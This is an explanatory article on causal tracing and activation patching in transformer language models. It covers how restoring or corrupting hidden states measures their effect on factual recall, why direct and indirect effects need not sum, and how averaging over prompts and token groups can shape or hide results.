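# Causal tracing of factual knowledge in transformers, and what averaging over prompts shows and hides

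## What is a stored fact, and what happens inside a transformer when it completes one?

Causal tracing is a method for finding which parts of a language model's computation matter when it completes a factual statement. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a good model continues with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They damaged the model's input, restored a single internal value from an undamaged run, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts, and claims about where language models store facts are often based on such averages.

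### Facts as triples

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). To elicit the fact, they write a prompt that names the subject, expresses the relation and stops just before the object. If the model supplies the object, they count the fact as stored. Meng and colleagues used a fairly generous version of this test. They let GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, continue each prompt with its most likely words, and kept the prompt if the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word.

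*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a run of the model uses only the text of the prompt and the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training. "Seattle" is not in the prompt, so the weights must contain the link between the Space Needle and Seattle in some form, whether in one place or spread over many. That form doesn't have to resemble a triple, which is the researchers' notation for the fact.

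A stored fact may be unlike a database entry. When Meng and colleagues rewrote facts by changing a model's weights, they found that the associations ran in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needed separate edits. A correct answer is also weaker evidence of storage than it may seem, because the words "in downtown" in a prompt already limit the likely answers to cities, and a model can sometimes be right by guessing a prominent one.

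The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for the same paper. It holds 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects, 749 objects and roughly 34 relations. They derived the records from ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts and hand-written wordings, whose subjects and objects all have entries in the public database Wikidata. Each wording is a template for one relation, with a gap for the subject. For example, "{} plays the sport of" can take LeBron James or any other athlete. One record fills the template "The headquarters of {} is in" with Gazi University. It lists the true object, Ankara, which is the only one causal tracing needs, and a false one, Glasgow, because the dataset's main purpose was to test whether researchers could overwrite a fact.

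### The grid of hidden states

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a subject's name often spans several tokens. The splits vary by model; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, uses four tokens for "Colosseum". The last subject token, such as "Electric" in "Mitsubishi Electric", is important in research on factual recall.

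For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called the embedding and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is $h_i^{(0)}$, where $i$ is the token's place in the prompt. Each layer then revises this vector in turn, and the result for token $i$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$. The hidden states form a grid with one row per token and one column per layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt gives 480 hidden states. Any of them might affect the answer, and causal tracing tests them one at a time.

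Every layer changes the running vector by addition:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from the layer's attention module and $m_i^{(l)}$ from its MLP module (short for multilayer perceptron).

The attention module moves information between tokens:

$$a_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{Attention}_l\left(\{\,h_j^{(l-1)} : j \le i\,\}\right)$$

Here $j$ runs from the first token of the prompt to token $i$. The module consists of several heads that work in parallel, each following the steps described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals. A head computes a query vector for token $i$ and a key vector for each token $j$. It compares the query with every key and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and a final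 matrix converts the average into an update for token $i$. If nearly all the weight falls on "Needle", the update consists almost entirely of information from the position of "Needle".

The MLP module transforms each token's vector separately:

$$u = \gamma\left(h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}\right), \qquad m_i^{(l)} = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\left(W_{\text{in}}\,u\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ normalises the vector, the matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the result $u$ into a much larger space, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ brings everything back to the original size. Each layer has its own pair of matrices. No token other than $i$ appears in the formula. If the MLP output at "Needle" reflects the word "Space", then attention must have carried that information across, in the same layer or an earlier one. (In some models, GPT-J among them, the attention and MLP modules work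 side by side instead of one after the other. Meng and colleagues traced GPT-J as well.)

Each layer only adds to a token's hidden state, so after the last layer of GPT-2 XL that state equals the token's embedding plus 96 contributions, one from each attention and MLP module. Barez and colleagues call this additive view central to the study of model internals, because it lets researchers measure or replace one module's contribution separately. The contributions still depend on one another, because every module computes its output from the sum so far. A change at layer 5 therefore alters what layers 6 to 48 compute.

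### Why a token draws only on earlier tokens

In the attention formula, the list of inputs stops at $h_i$ because token $i$ can use only itself and the tokens before it. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a text, and if a position could use later tokens, the answer would already be among its inputs.

Because of this restriction, the hidden states at "Space" are the same whether "Needle" or "Shuttle" follows, so the last subject token is the first position whose hidden states can reflect the whole name. The states at "Needle" can't reflect the later words "is in downtown", so they don't depend on which property of the Space Needle the prompt is about. The model predicts the answer at the end of the prompt, so anything it computes about the Space Needle at the subject's tokens can reach the output only if attention carries it there.

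The wording of the template can change what the states at the last subject token reflect. In "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", the relation comes before the name, so those states can reflect both. In "Gazi University is headquartered in", a paraphrase from the same CounterFact record, the name comes first, so they can reflect only the name.

### From the last hidden state to an answer

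The model reads its prediction from one cell of the grid: the hidden state of the last token after the last layer. A final matrix converts this vector into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, its probability is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the logit of "Seattle" is 2 points higher than the logit of "Portland". "Seattle" is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "Portland", whatever the other logits are. How probable "Seattle" is in absolute terms depends on every other token too, and its probability falls if "the" gains.

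Two natural ways to score an answer are the probability of the right token and the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of "Paris" against "Rome" for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The logit difference there depends only on the logits of those two words.

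A model can give the right token a surprisingly low probability even for a fact it "knows". Across the 1,000 prompts that passed Meng and colleagues' test, GPT-2 XL gave the right token an average probability of 27.0%. Some of the remaining probability presumably goes to acceptable English continuations that name the object later.

### Reading an activation and changing it

An activation is any value the network computes during a run, such as a hidden state or a module's output. The obvious way to look for a fact among the activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from them. If a probe can recover "Seattle" from the hidden state at "Needle", that hidden state contains the information.

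If a probe can predict a property from a model's activations, it does not follow that the model uses that property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to the procedure: researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe's accuracy does not depend on the model's own predictions. The review cites a test in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations, and found that removing a property that probes read easily did not necessarily harm the model much. However, in an earlier study of subject-verb agreement, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations,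 and the model's performance on hard cases improved. Probes therefore sometimes find what the model uses, but researchers cannot identify those cases from the probe's accuracy alone.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model uses to answer. Their probe read whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model. They broke the activations down into thousands of component features, then ranked the features once by how strongly the probe weighted them and once by how sensitive the model's own true-or-false answer was to them. The top 16 on the two lists had only two features in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both (drawn from longer versions of the lists) flipped 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that only the probe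 relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The features that mattered only to the probe therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but they were a poor guide to what drove them.

To learn whether the model uses an activation, researchers change it and see whether the answer changes. The crudest change is to set the activation to zero, but the result is hard to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a prompt like "The Colosseum is in" carries many pieces of information, including that the language is English, that the sentence states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing an activation may spoil the answer by destroying any of these. Replacing it with the corresponding activation from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes only the information about the landmark. Using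 an activation from an Italian version of the prompt would instead show where the model represents the language.

### Where the method came from

The logic of such replacements comes from the statistics of cause and effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) considered a drug that gives some patients headaches, which they treat with aspirin. The aspirin may also affect the disease, so part of the drug's total effect may be indirect. Holding everyone's aspirin intake constant isolates the drug's direct effect, but holding a variable constant can't isolate the indirect effect. Pearl's solution was to imagine withholding the drug while giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Any change in the patient's condition is then due to the aspirin. This is usually impossible with real patients because it requires observing the same person both with and without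 the drug, a difficulty that Robins and Greenland had raised in 1992.

Because a language model can be run on the same prompt any number of times, researchers can change one component and compare the results. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study gender bias, mainly in GPT-2 models. They treated individual neurons and attention heads as possible mediators, meaning components through which a word in the prompt affects the output. In their worked example, the model followed "The nurse said that" with "she" with a probability of 22.4% and "he" with 3.1%. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probability of "she" was 2.4% and that of "he" was 31.5%. To measure a component's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set that component to the value it takes for "man", and recorded how much the relative probabilities of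 the two pronouns changed. Much of the effect was concentrated in a small part of the network.

Two years later, Meng and colleagues applied the idea to facts. The intact name of the subject corresponds to the drug, and adding random noise to the name's embeddings corresponds to withholding it. A hidden state from the undamaged run, put back in its place in the grid, corresponds to the aspirin.

Overwriting activations in one run with activations from another is now usually called activation patching, and "causal tracing" usually means the form of it that Meng and colleagues applied to facts. But Zhang and Nanda treat the two terms as synonyms in one place and reserve "causal tracing" for the version with random noise in another. Heimersheim and Nanda found the same ambiguity across the literature and advise against using the term "causal tracing". Readers who see it in a paper have to check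 how the researchers damaged the prompt.

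## How does causal tracing measure the effect of one activation on one prompt?

Meng and colleagues' method runs a model three times on one prompt. The clean run uses the intact prompt, the corrupted run adds noise to the subject's embeddings, and the restored run repeats the corrupted run with one hidden state set back to its clean value. If the right answer is much more probable in the restored run than in the corrupted run, that hidden state holds information about the subject that the rest of the model can turn into the answer.

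### The procedure

Arora (2023), in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, published a short program that carries out these runs in GPT-2 XL on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". The prompt has seven tokens, and the subject takes up the first four ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le"). The full procedure is:

1. Run the model on the intact prompt. Save the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ of every token $i$ after every layer $l$, and record the probability of "Seattle".
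2. For each subject token, draw a noise vector $\epsilon_i$ of the same length as the embedding. Draw each entry from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings over a body of text.
3. Run the model again with $h_i^{(0)} + \epsilon_i$ in place of $h_i^{(0)}$ at every subject token. Change nothing else, and record the probability of "Seattle".
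4. Choose one token and one layer. Run the model a third time with the same noise. When it reaches the chosen layer, overwrite the chosen token's hidden state with the one saved in step 1. Let the model compute the remaining layers as usual, and record the probability of "Seattle".
5. Repeat step 4 for every token and every layer.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with fresh noise and average the recorded probabilities. Meng and colleagues used ten draws of noise per prompt.

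For GPT-2 XL, $3\sigma$ is about 0.135. The probability of "Seattle" was 97.6% in Arora's clean run and 2.6% in the corrupted run, where the five most probable tokens were "Los", "San", "Seattle", "Toronto" and "Chicago". The noise had hidden which landmark the prompt was about, but the words "is in downtown" were intact, so the model still predicted cities. Causal tracing therefore measures little effect from restoring a component that only registers that the answer should be a city, because that component does much the same thing in both runs.

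The restored run has to reuse the noise from the corrupted run, as Arora's program does. With fresh noise, the change in probability would partly reflect the difference between the two noise samples.

Restoring one cell of the grid leaves most of the others corrupted. Suppose we restore the hidden state of "le" after layer 15. Layer 16 then computes its update for "le" from a clean state, but its attention module also reads the corrupted states of "The", "Space" and "Need". The tokens after the subject then draw on this mix of clean and corrupted information.

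The results for some cells are known in advance, which is useful for testing code. Overwriting the last token's state after the last layer always restores the clean probability, because the model computes its prediction from that state alone. Overwriting any state at a token before the subject changes nothing, because the noise can't reach those tokens and their states are the same in both runs. Arora's prompt has seven tokens and the model has 48 layers, so covering every cell takes 336 restored runs for each draw of noise.

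### The total effect and the indirect effect

Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect (TE) is the probability lost to the noise:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

The indirect effect (IE) of a hidden state is the probability regained by restoring it:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

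*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a similar prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of". "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. Suppose that restoring one hidden state raises the probability to 0.60 (an invented value). The indirect effect of that state is then 0.60 − 0.001 = 0.599.

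The fractional effect is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, here 0.599 / 0.922, or about 0.65. It is 0 if restoring the state leaves the answer's probability unchanged, and 1 if it returns the probability to its value in the clean run. It is negative if restoring the state makes the answer even less probable, and greater than 1 if the answer ends up more probable than in the clean run.

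Hase and colleagues describe the tracing effect as an estimate of how much information about the fact a hidden state contains. But a fractional effect of 0.65 doesn't mean that the state contains 65% of that information, because other states may have equally large fractional effects on the same prompt.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) points out that researchers can compute a component's effect exactly for a fixed input and a fixed corruption by running the network under each condition. Statistical uncertainty arises when the noise or the prompt varies.

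### Why direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total

Under Pearl's definitions, subtracting the effect recovered by restoring one activation from the total effect does not generally give the direct effect, which is the part that bypasses the activation. For example, if restoring the activation recovers 0.599 of a total effect of 0.922, the direct effect need not be the remaining 0.323.

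Let $x$ stand for the clean subject and $x^*$ for the corrupted one. Let $Z(x)$ and $Z(x^*)$ be the values that the chosen activation takes in the clean and corrupted runs. Finally, let $Y(\cdot,\cdot)$ be the probability of the right answer, given a subject and a value for the activation. Pearl's natural indirect effect changes only the activation:

$$\mathrm{NIE}(x, x^*) = Y(x^*, Z(x)) - Y(x^*, Z(x^*))$$

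The first term is the restored run and the second is the corrupted run, so this is exactly the IE of causal tracing. The natural direct effect changes only the subject and holds the activation at its corrupted value:

$$\mathrm{NDE}(x, x^*) = Y(x, Z(x^*)) - Y(x^*, Z(x^*))$$

In Pearl's drug example, this is what the drug achieves when patients take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. For a language model, the equivalent is a fourth run, on the clean prompt, with one activation overwritten by its corrupted value. The four runs for the Space Needle prompt might look like this:

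| | Activation at its clean value | Activation at its corrupted value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean subject | 0.923 | 0.70 (invented) |
| Corrupted subject | 0.60 (invented) | 0.001 |

Two routes lead from the corrupted run to the clean one, and the steps of each add up to the total effect of 0.922. The first route restores the activation, which adds 0.599 (the indirect effect), and then restores the rest of the run, which adds 0.323. The second restores the subject while holding the activation at its corrupted value, which adds 0.699 (the direct effect), and then releases the activation, which adds 0.223. Because the indirect and direct effects are the first steps of different routes, they need not add up to the total effect, and here their sum is 1.298, well above it.

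What does add up is the indirect effect and the rest of its own route. To see this, add and subtract $Y(x^*, Z(x))$ in the total effect:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{TE} &= Y(x, Z(x)) - Y(x^*, Z(x^*)) \\ &= \big[Y(x^*, Z(x)) - Y(x^*, Z(x^*))\big] - \big[Y(x^*, Z(x)) - Y(x, Z(x))\big] \\ &= \mathrm{NIE}(x, x^*) - \mathrm{NDE}(x^*, x)\end{aligned}$$

The last term is the direct effect of the reverse change, which corrupts the subject in the clean run while holding the activation at its clean value. In the example, this effect is 0.60 − 0.923 = −0.323, so the formula gives 0.599 − (−0.323) = 0.922. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the formula reduces to the familiar sum of direct and indirect effects, but transformers are not linear.

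The direct and indirect effects can also add up to less than the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's direct effect on this patient is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, but the patient recovers when treated.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the discrepancy the interaction. It equals the total effect minus the direct and indirect effects, and is −0.376 in the Space Needle example. They prove that its size depends on how far the corruption moves the chosen activation, how far it moves everything that bypasses the activation, and how sharply the model's output curves between the four runs.

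This helps explain why Vig and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads nearly added up to the total effect in their work on gender bias. They made only a small change to the prompt, usually "she" to "he", and Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that small changes keep the interaction small. Adding strong noise to every token of a subject's name is a much larger change, so there is little reason to expect the effects to add up as closely when tracing facts.

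Meng and colleagues left direct effects out of their analysis because they found them noisy and uninformative, so the published traces show only indirect effects.

### Why the effects of different activations do not sum

The effects of restoring two activations separately need not add up to the effect of restoring both together. Consider two hidden states, A and B, on a prompt where the right answer has a probability of 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

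Suppose that either state, A or B, is enough for the model to produce the answer. Restoring A alone raises the answer's probability from 0 to 1, and so does restoring B alone. The two measured effects sum to 2, although restoring both states would raise the probability by only 1. Now suppose that the model needs both states. Restoring either one alone leaves the other corrupted and the answer wrong, so each has a measured effect of 0, although restoring them together would raise the probability to 1.

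Restoring either of two hidden states of the same token is often enough to bring the answer back. The state of "le" after layer 16 equals its state after layer 15 plus two updates, so the two states share much of their information. Adding up the effects along a row of the grid would therefore count the same information repeatedly.

Even when two activations act independently, their effects on probability can fail to sum, because probability is not a linear function of the logits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that restoring A or B alone raises the logit of "Seattle" by 3 and restoring both raises it by 6, with all other logits fixed. If the probability of "Seattle" starts at 0.001, restoring either activation alone raises it to about 0.02, while restoring both raises it to about 0.29. The joint effect on probability is more than seven times the sum of the separate effects, even though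 the effects on the logit add exactly.

Vig and colleagues compared the effect of changing many components at once with the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. When they changed all the neurons in GPT-2 small at once, the effect on their measure of gender bias was 112.3, while the separate effects summed to 4.0. Some of this gap probably comes from the measure, a ratio of two probabilities, in which separate contributions to the logits multiply. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by between 0.7% and 11.3% across several GPT-2 models. Whether effects roughly add up therefore has to be checked for each kind of component and each task.

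### Restoration windows

When Meng and colleagues moved from hidden states to modules, they found that restoring the output of one MLP or attention module at one token generally did almost nothing. Restoring a hidden state also restores everything that earlier layers contributed at that token, whereas a module's output is only one of many increments to that state. If the model builds up its answer over several layers, no single increment may be enough to recover it.

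They solved this by restoring a module's output in ten neighbouring layers at once. For a window centred on layer $l$, they restored layers $l-4$ to $l+5$ at one token and plotted the result at layer $l$. The window contains fewer layers near the bottom or top of the model. On individual prompts, restoring at least one window of MLP outputs typically brought the answer's probability almost back to its clean value.

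A window of ten layers has no middle layer, so conventions for numbering it differ. For "layer 20", Arora's program restores layers 15 to 24 ($l-5$ to $l+4$), while Meng and colleagues describe restoring layers 16 to 25. Hase and colleagues used a window of five by default, which has a middle layer.

Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window of layers together with restoring each layer alone. They did both for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token, and added up the single-layer effects over each window. When they corrupted the prompt with noise and measured the effect in probability, the joint effect at its peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for windows of five and 1.59 times for windows of ten.

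Restoring a window of layers may have a larger effect than restoring a single layer for two reasons. The layers in a window may carry out a computation together that none of them can do alone. A window may also block corrupted information. If researchers restore only the MLP output at layer 15, the MLP modules at layers 16 and above still compute from a largely corrupted state, and their outputs can counteract the restored one. Restoring a window also overwrites some of those outputs.

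A large effect plotted at layer 20 is therefore the effect of the whole ten-layer window and doesn't show which layers were responsible. Moving the window up by one layer replaces only one of the ten, so neighbouring points on the plot tend to be similar even if only one layer matters.

### Restoring activations and corrupting them

Causal tracing puts clean activations into a corrupted run. Researchers can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run and measure how much worse the model's answer gets. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the first experiment tests whether an activation is sufficient to recover the answer, while the second tests whether it is necessary for keeping it.

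In the table of four runs above, restoring the activation raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.60, which is 65% of the total effect. Corrupting the same activation in the clean run lowered the probability from 0.923 to 0.70, only 24% of the total effect. The two hypothetical states, A and B, show the contrast at its most extreme:

| | Gain from restoring one state | Loss from corrupting one state |
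|---|---|---|
| Either state suffices | 1 | 0 |
| Both states are needed | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the correct answer depends on two states, A and B. If either state is enough to produce it, corrupting A has no effect because B is still clean, so corrupting tends to miss components that have substitutes. If both states are needed, corrupting either one prevents the correct answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it, so restoring tends to miss components that work only in combination.

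Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's output makes the model predict "Prize" again, but restoring only the head's output or one of the embeddings does not. Corrupting any one of these components in the clean run stops the model from predicting "Prize". Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean value already includes the effect of the head's copying. A large indirect effect at one component is therefore not evidence that earlier components are unimportant.

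"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here, because the restored activation suffices only in combination with the intact words "is in downtown" and all the model's later layers.

Restoring an activation and corrupting it can give very different estimates of its effect. In one well-studied task, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured effects on the logit difference between the two names, using unrelated names in the corrupted prompts. Restoring one of the name movers raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect among the model's 144 heads. Corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered it by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect. The nine heads that help to detect the repeated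 name had almost no effect when restored, but all ranked in the top 26 when corrupted.

Such gaps appear on more than one task. In GPT-2 XL, the model that Meng and colleagues mainly traced, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of just 0.10 on a task that involves predicting a later year than the one in the prompt. None of the tasks was factual recall, so the size of the gap for facts is unknown.

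Measuring components one at a time can understate the importance of a group whose members substitute for each other. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that disabling GPT-2's three main name mover heads changed the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, because backup heads were still available. Disabling all eleven main and backup heads together changed it by 1.30. The heads' separate effects add up to 0.67, about half of that.

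But if corrupting a component has a weak effect and restoring it has a strong one, that does not prove the component has a substitute. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in four backup heads, then measured the heads' effects again with the name movers corrupted. If the heads were substitutes for the name movers, their effects should have been larger this time, but three of the four had about the same effect as before.

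The names of these quantities are confusing. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined a "pure direct effect" and a "total indirect effect" in 1992, which do add up to the total effect. In the example they are 0.699 and 0.223, the two steps of the route that restores the subject first. Pearl adopted their direct effect and renamed it "natural".

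Causal tracing restores an activation in a corrupted run to measure what Pearl calls the natural indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the pure indirect effect and use "natural indirect effect" for the loss from corrupting an activation in a clean run. Méloux and colleagues also define the natural indirect effect by corrupting an activation, but they subtract the clean value from the corrupted one, so a helpful component has a negative score. To compare indirect effects from different papers, readers need to know which run the researchers started from and which value they subtracted.

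### Severing a module

A restored hidden state can influence the answer through many paths. If researchers restore the state of "le" after layer 5, the change may pass through the MLP modules at "le" in later layers, or it may reach other tokens through attention without passing through those modules. The indirect effect is a single number that combines the influence of all these paths.

To separate them, Meng and colleagues severed the MLP modules. They first saved the output $m_{i*}^{(k)}$ of every MLP module at token $i$ in the corrupted run. They then restored the hidden state of that token after layer $l$, as usual, but forced each later MLP module at the token to keep its corrupted output:

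$$h_i^{(k)} = h_i^{(k-1)} + a_i^{(k)} + m_{i*}^{(k)} \qquad \text{for } k > l$$

The attention modules and the MLP modules at other tokens still respond to the restored state, but the MLP modules at token $i$ do not. Any remaining indirect effect must come through paths that bypass those modules.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that restoring a state raises the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.60 normally, but only to 0.15 with the MLP modules severed. The indirect effect falls from 0.599 to 0.149, so most of it depends on those modules responding to the restored state. Meng and colleagues also severed the attention modules to check whether any drop was specific to the MLP modules.

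Freezing the modules at their corrupted values doesn't change the corrupted run, because the modules already have those values there, so $P_*[o]$ remains a valid baseline for both measurements. Setting their outputs to zero instead would damage the run further and shift the baseline.

Pearl introduced the general idea as a path-specific effect. To isolate the influence along chosen paths, one lets the cause change along them and gives every other path the value it would have had without the change. Severing applies this to all modules of one type at one token. If a path runs through both an MLP module and an attention module, severing either one can remove the same part of the effect, and the two drops can add up to more than the effect itself. The drop from severing the MLP modules is therefore not a fixed share of the effect that belongs to them.

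In path patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe it, researchers change only what one component passes to a single later component. Suppose component A affects the output, and component B reads from A and also affects the output. A may work entirely through B, or it may act on the output directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching of A and B can give the same results in both cases. Patching only the connection from A to the output tells them apart, because it has an effect only if A acts on the output directly.

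## How are effects from many prompts combined into an average?

A causal trace describes a single prompt. To describe recall in general, Meng and colleagues averaged effects over their 1,000 prompts. They called the mean of a component's indirect effects the average indirect effect (AIE) and the mean of the total effects the average total effect (ATE). The noise reduced the right answer's mean probability from 27.0% to 8.47%, and they reported an ATE of 18.6%.

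### What the average estimates

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much the hidden state of the last subject token after layer 15 matters when a model completes a fact. Let $c$ stand for that component, $x$ for a prompt, $\epsilon$ for a draw of noise and $D$ for the population of prompts that the claim is about. The quantity of interest, or estimand, is the mean effect over that population:

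$$\mathrm{AIE}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\mathrm{IE}(c;\, x, \epsilon)\big]$$

Nobody can run every prompt with every possible draw of noise, so researchers estimate this mean from $n$ prompts with $K$ draws each:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AIE}}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{IE}(c;\, x_i, \epsilon_{ik})$$

Meng and colleagues used $n = 1{,}000$ and $K = 10$. The estimate differs from the estimand by a sampling error, which tends to shrink as the sample grows. But a larger sample does not fix a mismatch between the prompts in $D$ and the facts a researcher wants to describe.

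A component's average indirect effect (AIE) depends partly on the mix of relations in the dataset $D$. In an invented example, a component has an AIE of 0.30 on prompts about headquarters and 0.10 on prompts about sports. For the same model, a dataset with 80% headquarters prompts and 20% sports prompts gives an AIE of 0.26, and an evenly split one gives 0.20.

Some researchers average in stages. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied ATLAS, a model that answers questions with the help of retrieved documents. They averaged first over the prompts for each template and then over the templates. This keeps the relations with the most prompts from dominating the average, but it can give a lot of weight to a few prompts. Their data had 101 questions asking for a country's or region's capital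 and only three asking for someone's father. If all templates count equally, each question about a father has about 34 times the weight of a question about a capital.

The order of averaging doesn't affect raw effects if every prompt has the same number of noise draws, but it does affect fractional effects. Suppose a prompt has a clean probability of 0.50. One draw of noise lowers it to 0.05, and restoring a state raises it to 0.41. Another draw lowers it only to 0.45, and restoring the state changes nothing. The two fractional effects are 0.8 and 0, so their mean is 0.40. If we instead average the indirect and total effects over the draws and then divide, we get 0.18 / 0.25, or 0.72.

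### Grouping tokens by role

Prompts differ in length, so researchers can't simply average the effects at the fourth token of every prompt. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the fourth token is "le", the end of the subject's name. If another prompt starts with a two-token name, its fourth token is part of the relation.

Meng and colleagues solved this by grouping tokens according to their role. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, who followed the same approach, list six groups:

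| Group | Tokens in the Space Needle prompt |
|---|---|
| First subject token | The |
| Middle subject tokens | Space, Need |
| Last subject token | le |
| First token after the subject | is |
| Further tokens | in |
| Last token | downtown |

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so this grouping gives 288 averages for each kind of component, whatever the length of the prompts. Longer inputs need more groups. Farahani and Johansson used eleven because their prompts contained a question and a context passage that named both the subject and the object.

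A single-token group, such as the last subject token, has one value per prompt. The middle subject tokens and the further tokens are harder to average because their number varies. Suppose one name has a single middle token with an effect of 0.20, and another has four middle tokens with an effect of 0.05 each. If we average within each prompt first, the group's mean is 0.125. If we pool all five tokens, it is 0.08, because the longer name counts four times as much as the shorter one. Names of one or two tokens have no middle tokens, so the group's average describes only the longer names.

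A third option is to add up the effects within each group, as Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) did for connections between components in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. They divided each prompt into spans with a shared meaning, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both counted as the subject. They summed the scores within each span, then averaged the sums over prompts. In the example above, this method gives 0.20, the highest of the three figures.

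At each layer, Hase and colleagues took the largest effect at any token instead of grouping tokens. This reduced the grid for each fact to a single curve across layers. The curve doesn't show which token produced each effect, and neighbouring points may come from different tokens. Taking the maximum also favours values that are high because of the noise, so the curve tends to be somewhat too high.

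Any grouping merges tokens that may have different effects. For example, the group of further tokens can include both a preposition and the noun that shows which relation the prompt is about. If only the noun has an effect, the average understates it.

A badly placed boundary can also create a misleading pattern. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) traced how a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model weighs conflicting claims in a group conversation. They split each description of a source's analysis into a part about methods and a part about statistics. In one condition, the description was a single phrase of technical jargon, and their fixed boundary cut through it. Restoring the first half moved the model's estimate away from its clean value, while restoring the second half moved it closer. They attribute the opposite signs to the arbitrary split rather than to a difference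 in what the halves do.

### Whose average it is

Researchers usually trace only facts that the model completes correctly, because it may not have stored the others. The AIE is therefore a mean over the correctly completed facts alone. This filter can exclude most of the facts tested. Hase and colleagues counted a fact as known if GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, produced the right object within 36 tokens. It did so for 32.6% of the facts they tried, leaving a sample of 652. Farahani and Johansson required a correct answer both with and without the retrieved context.

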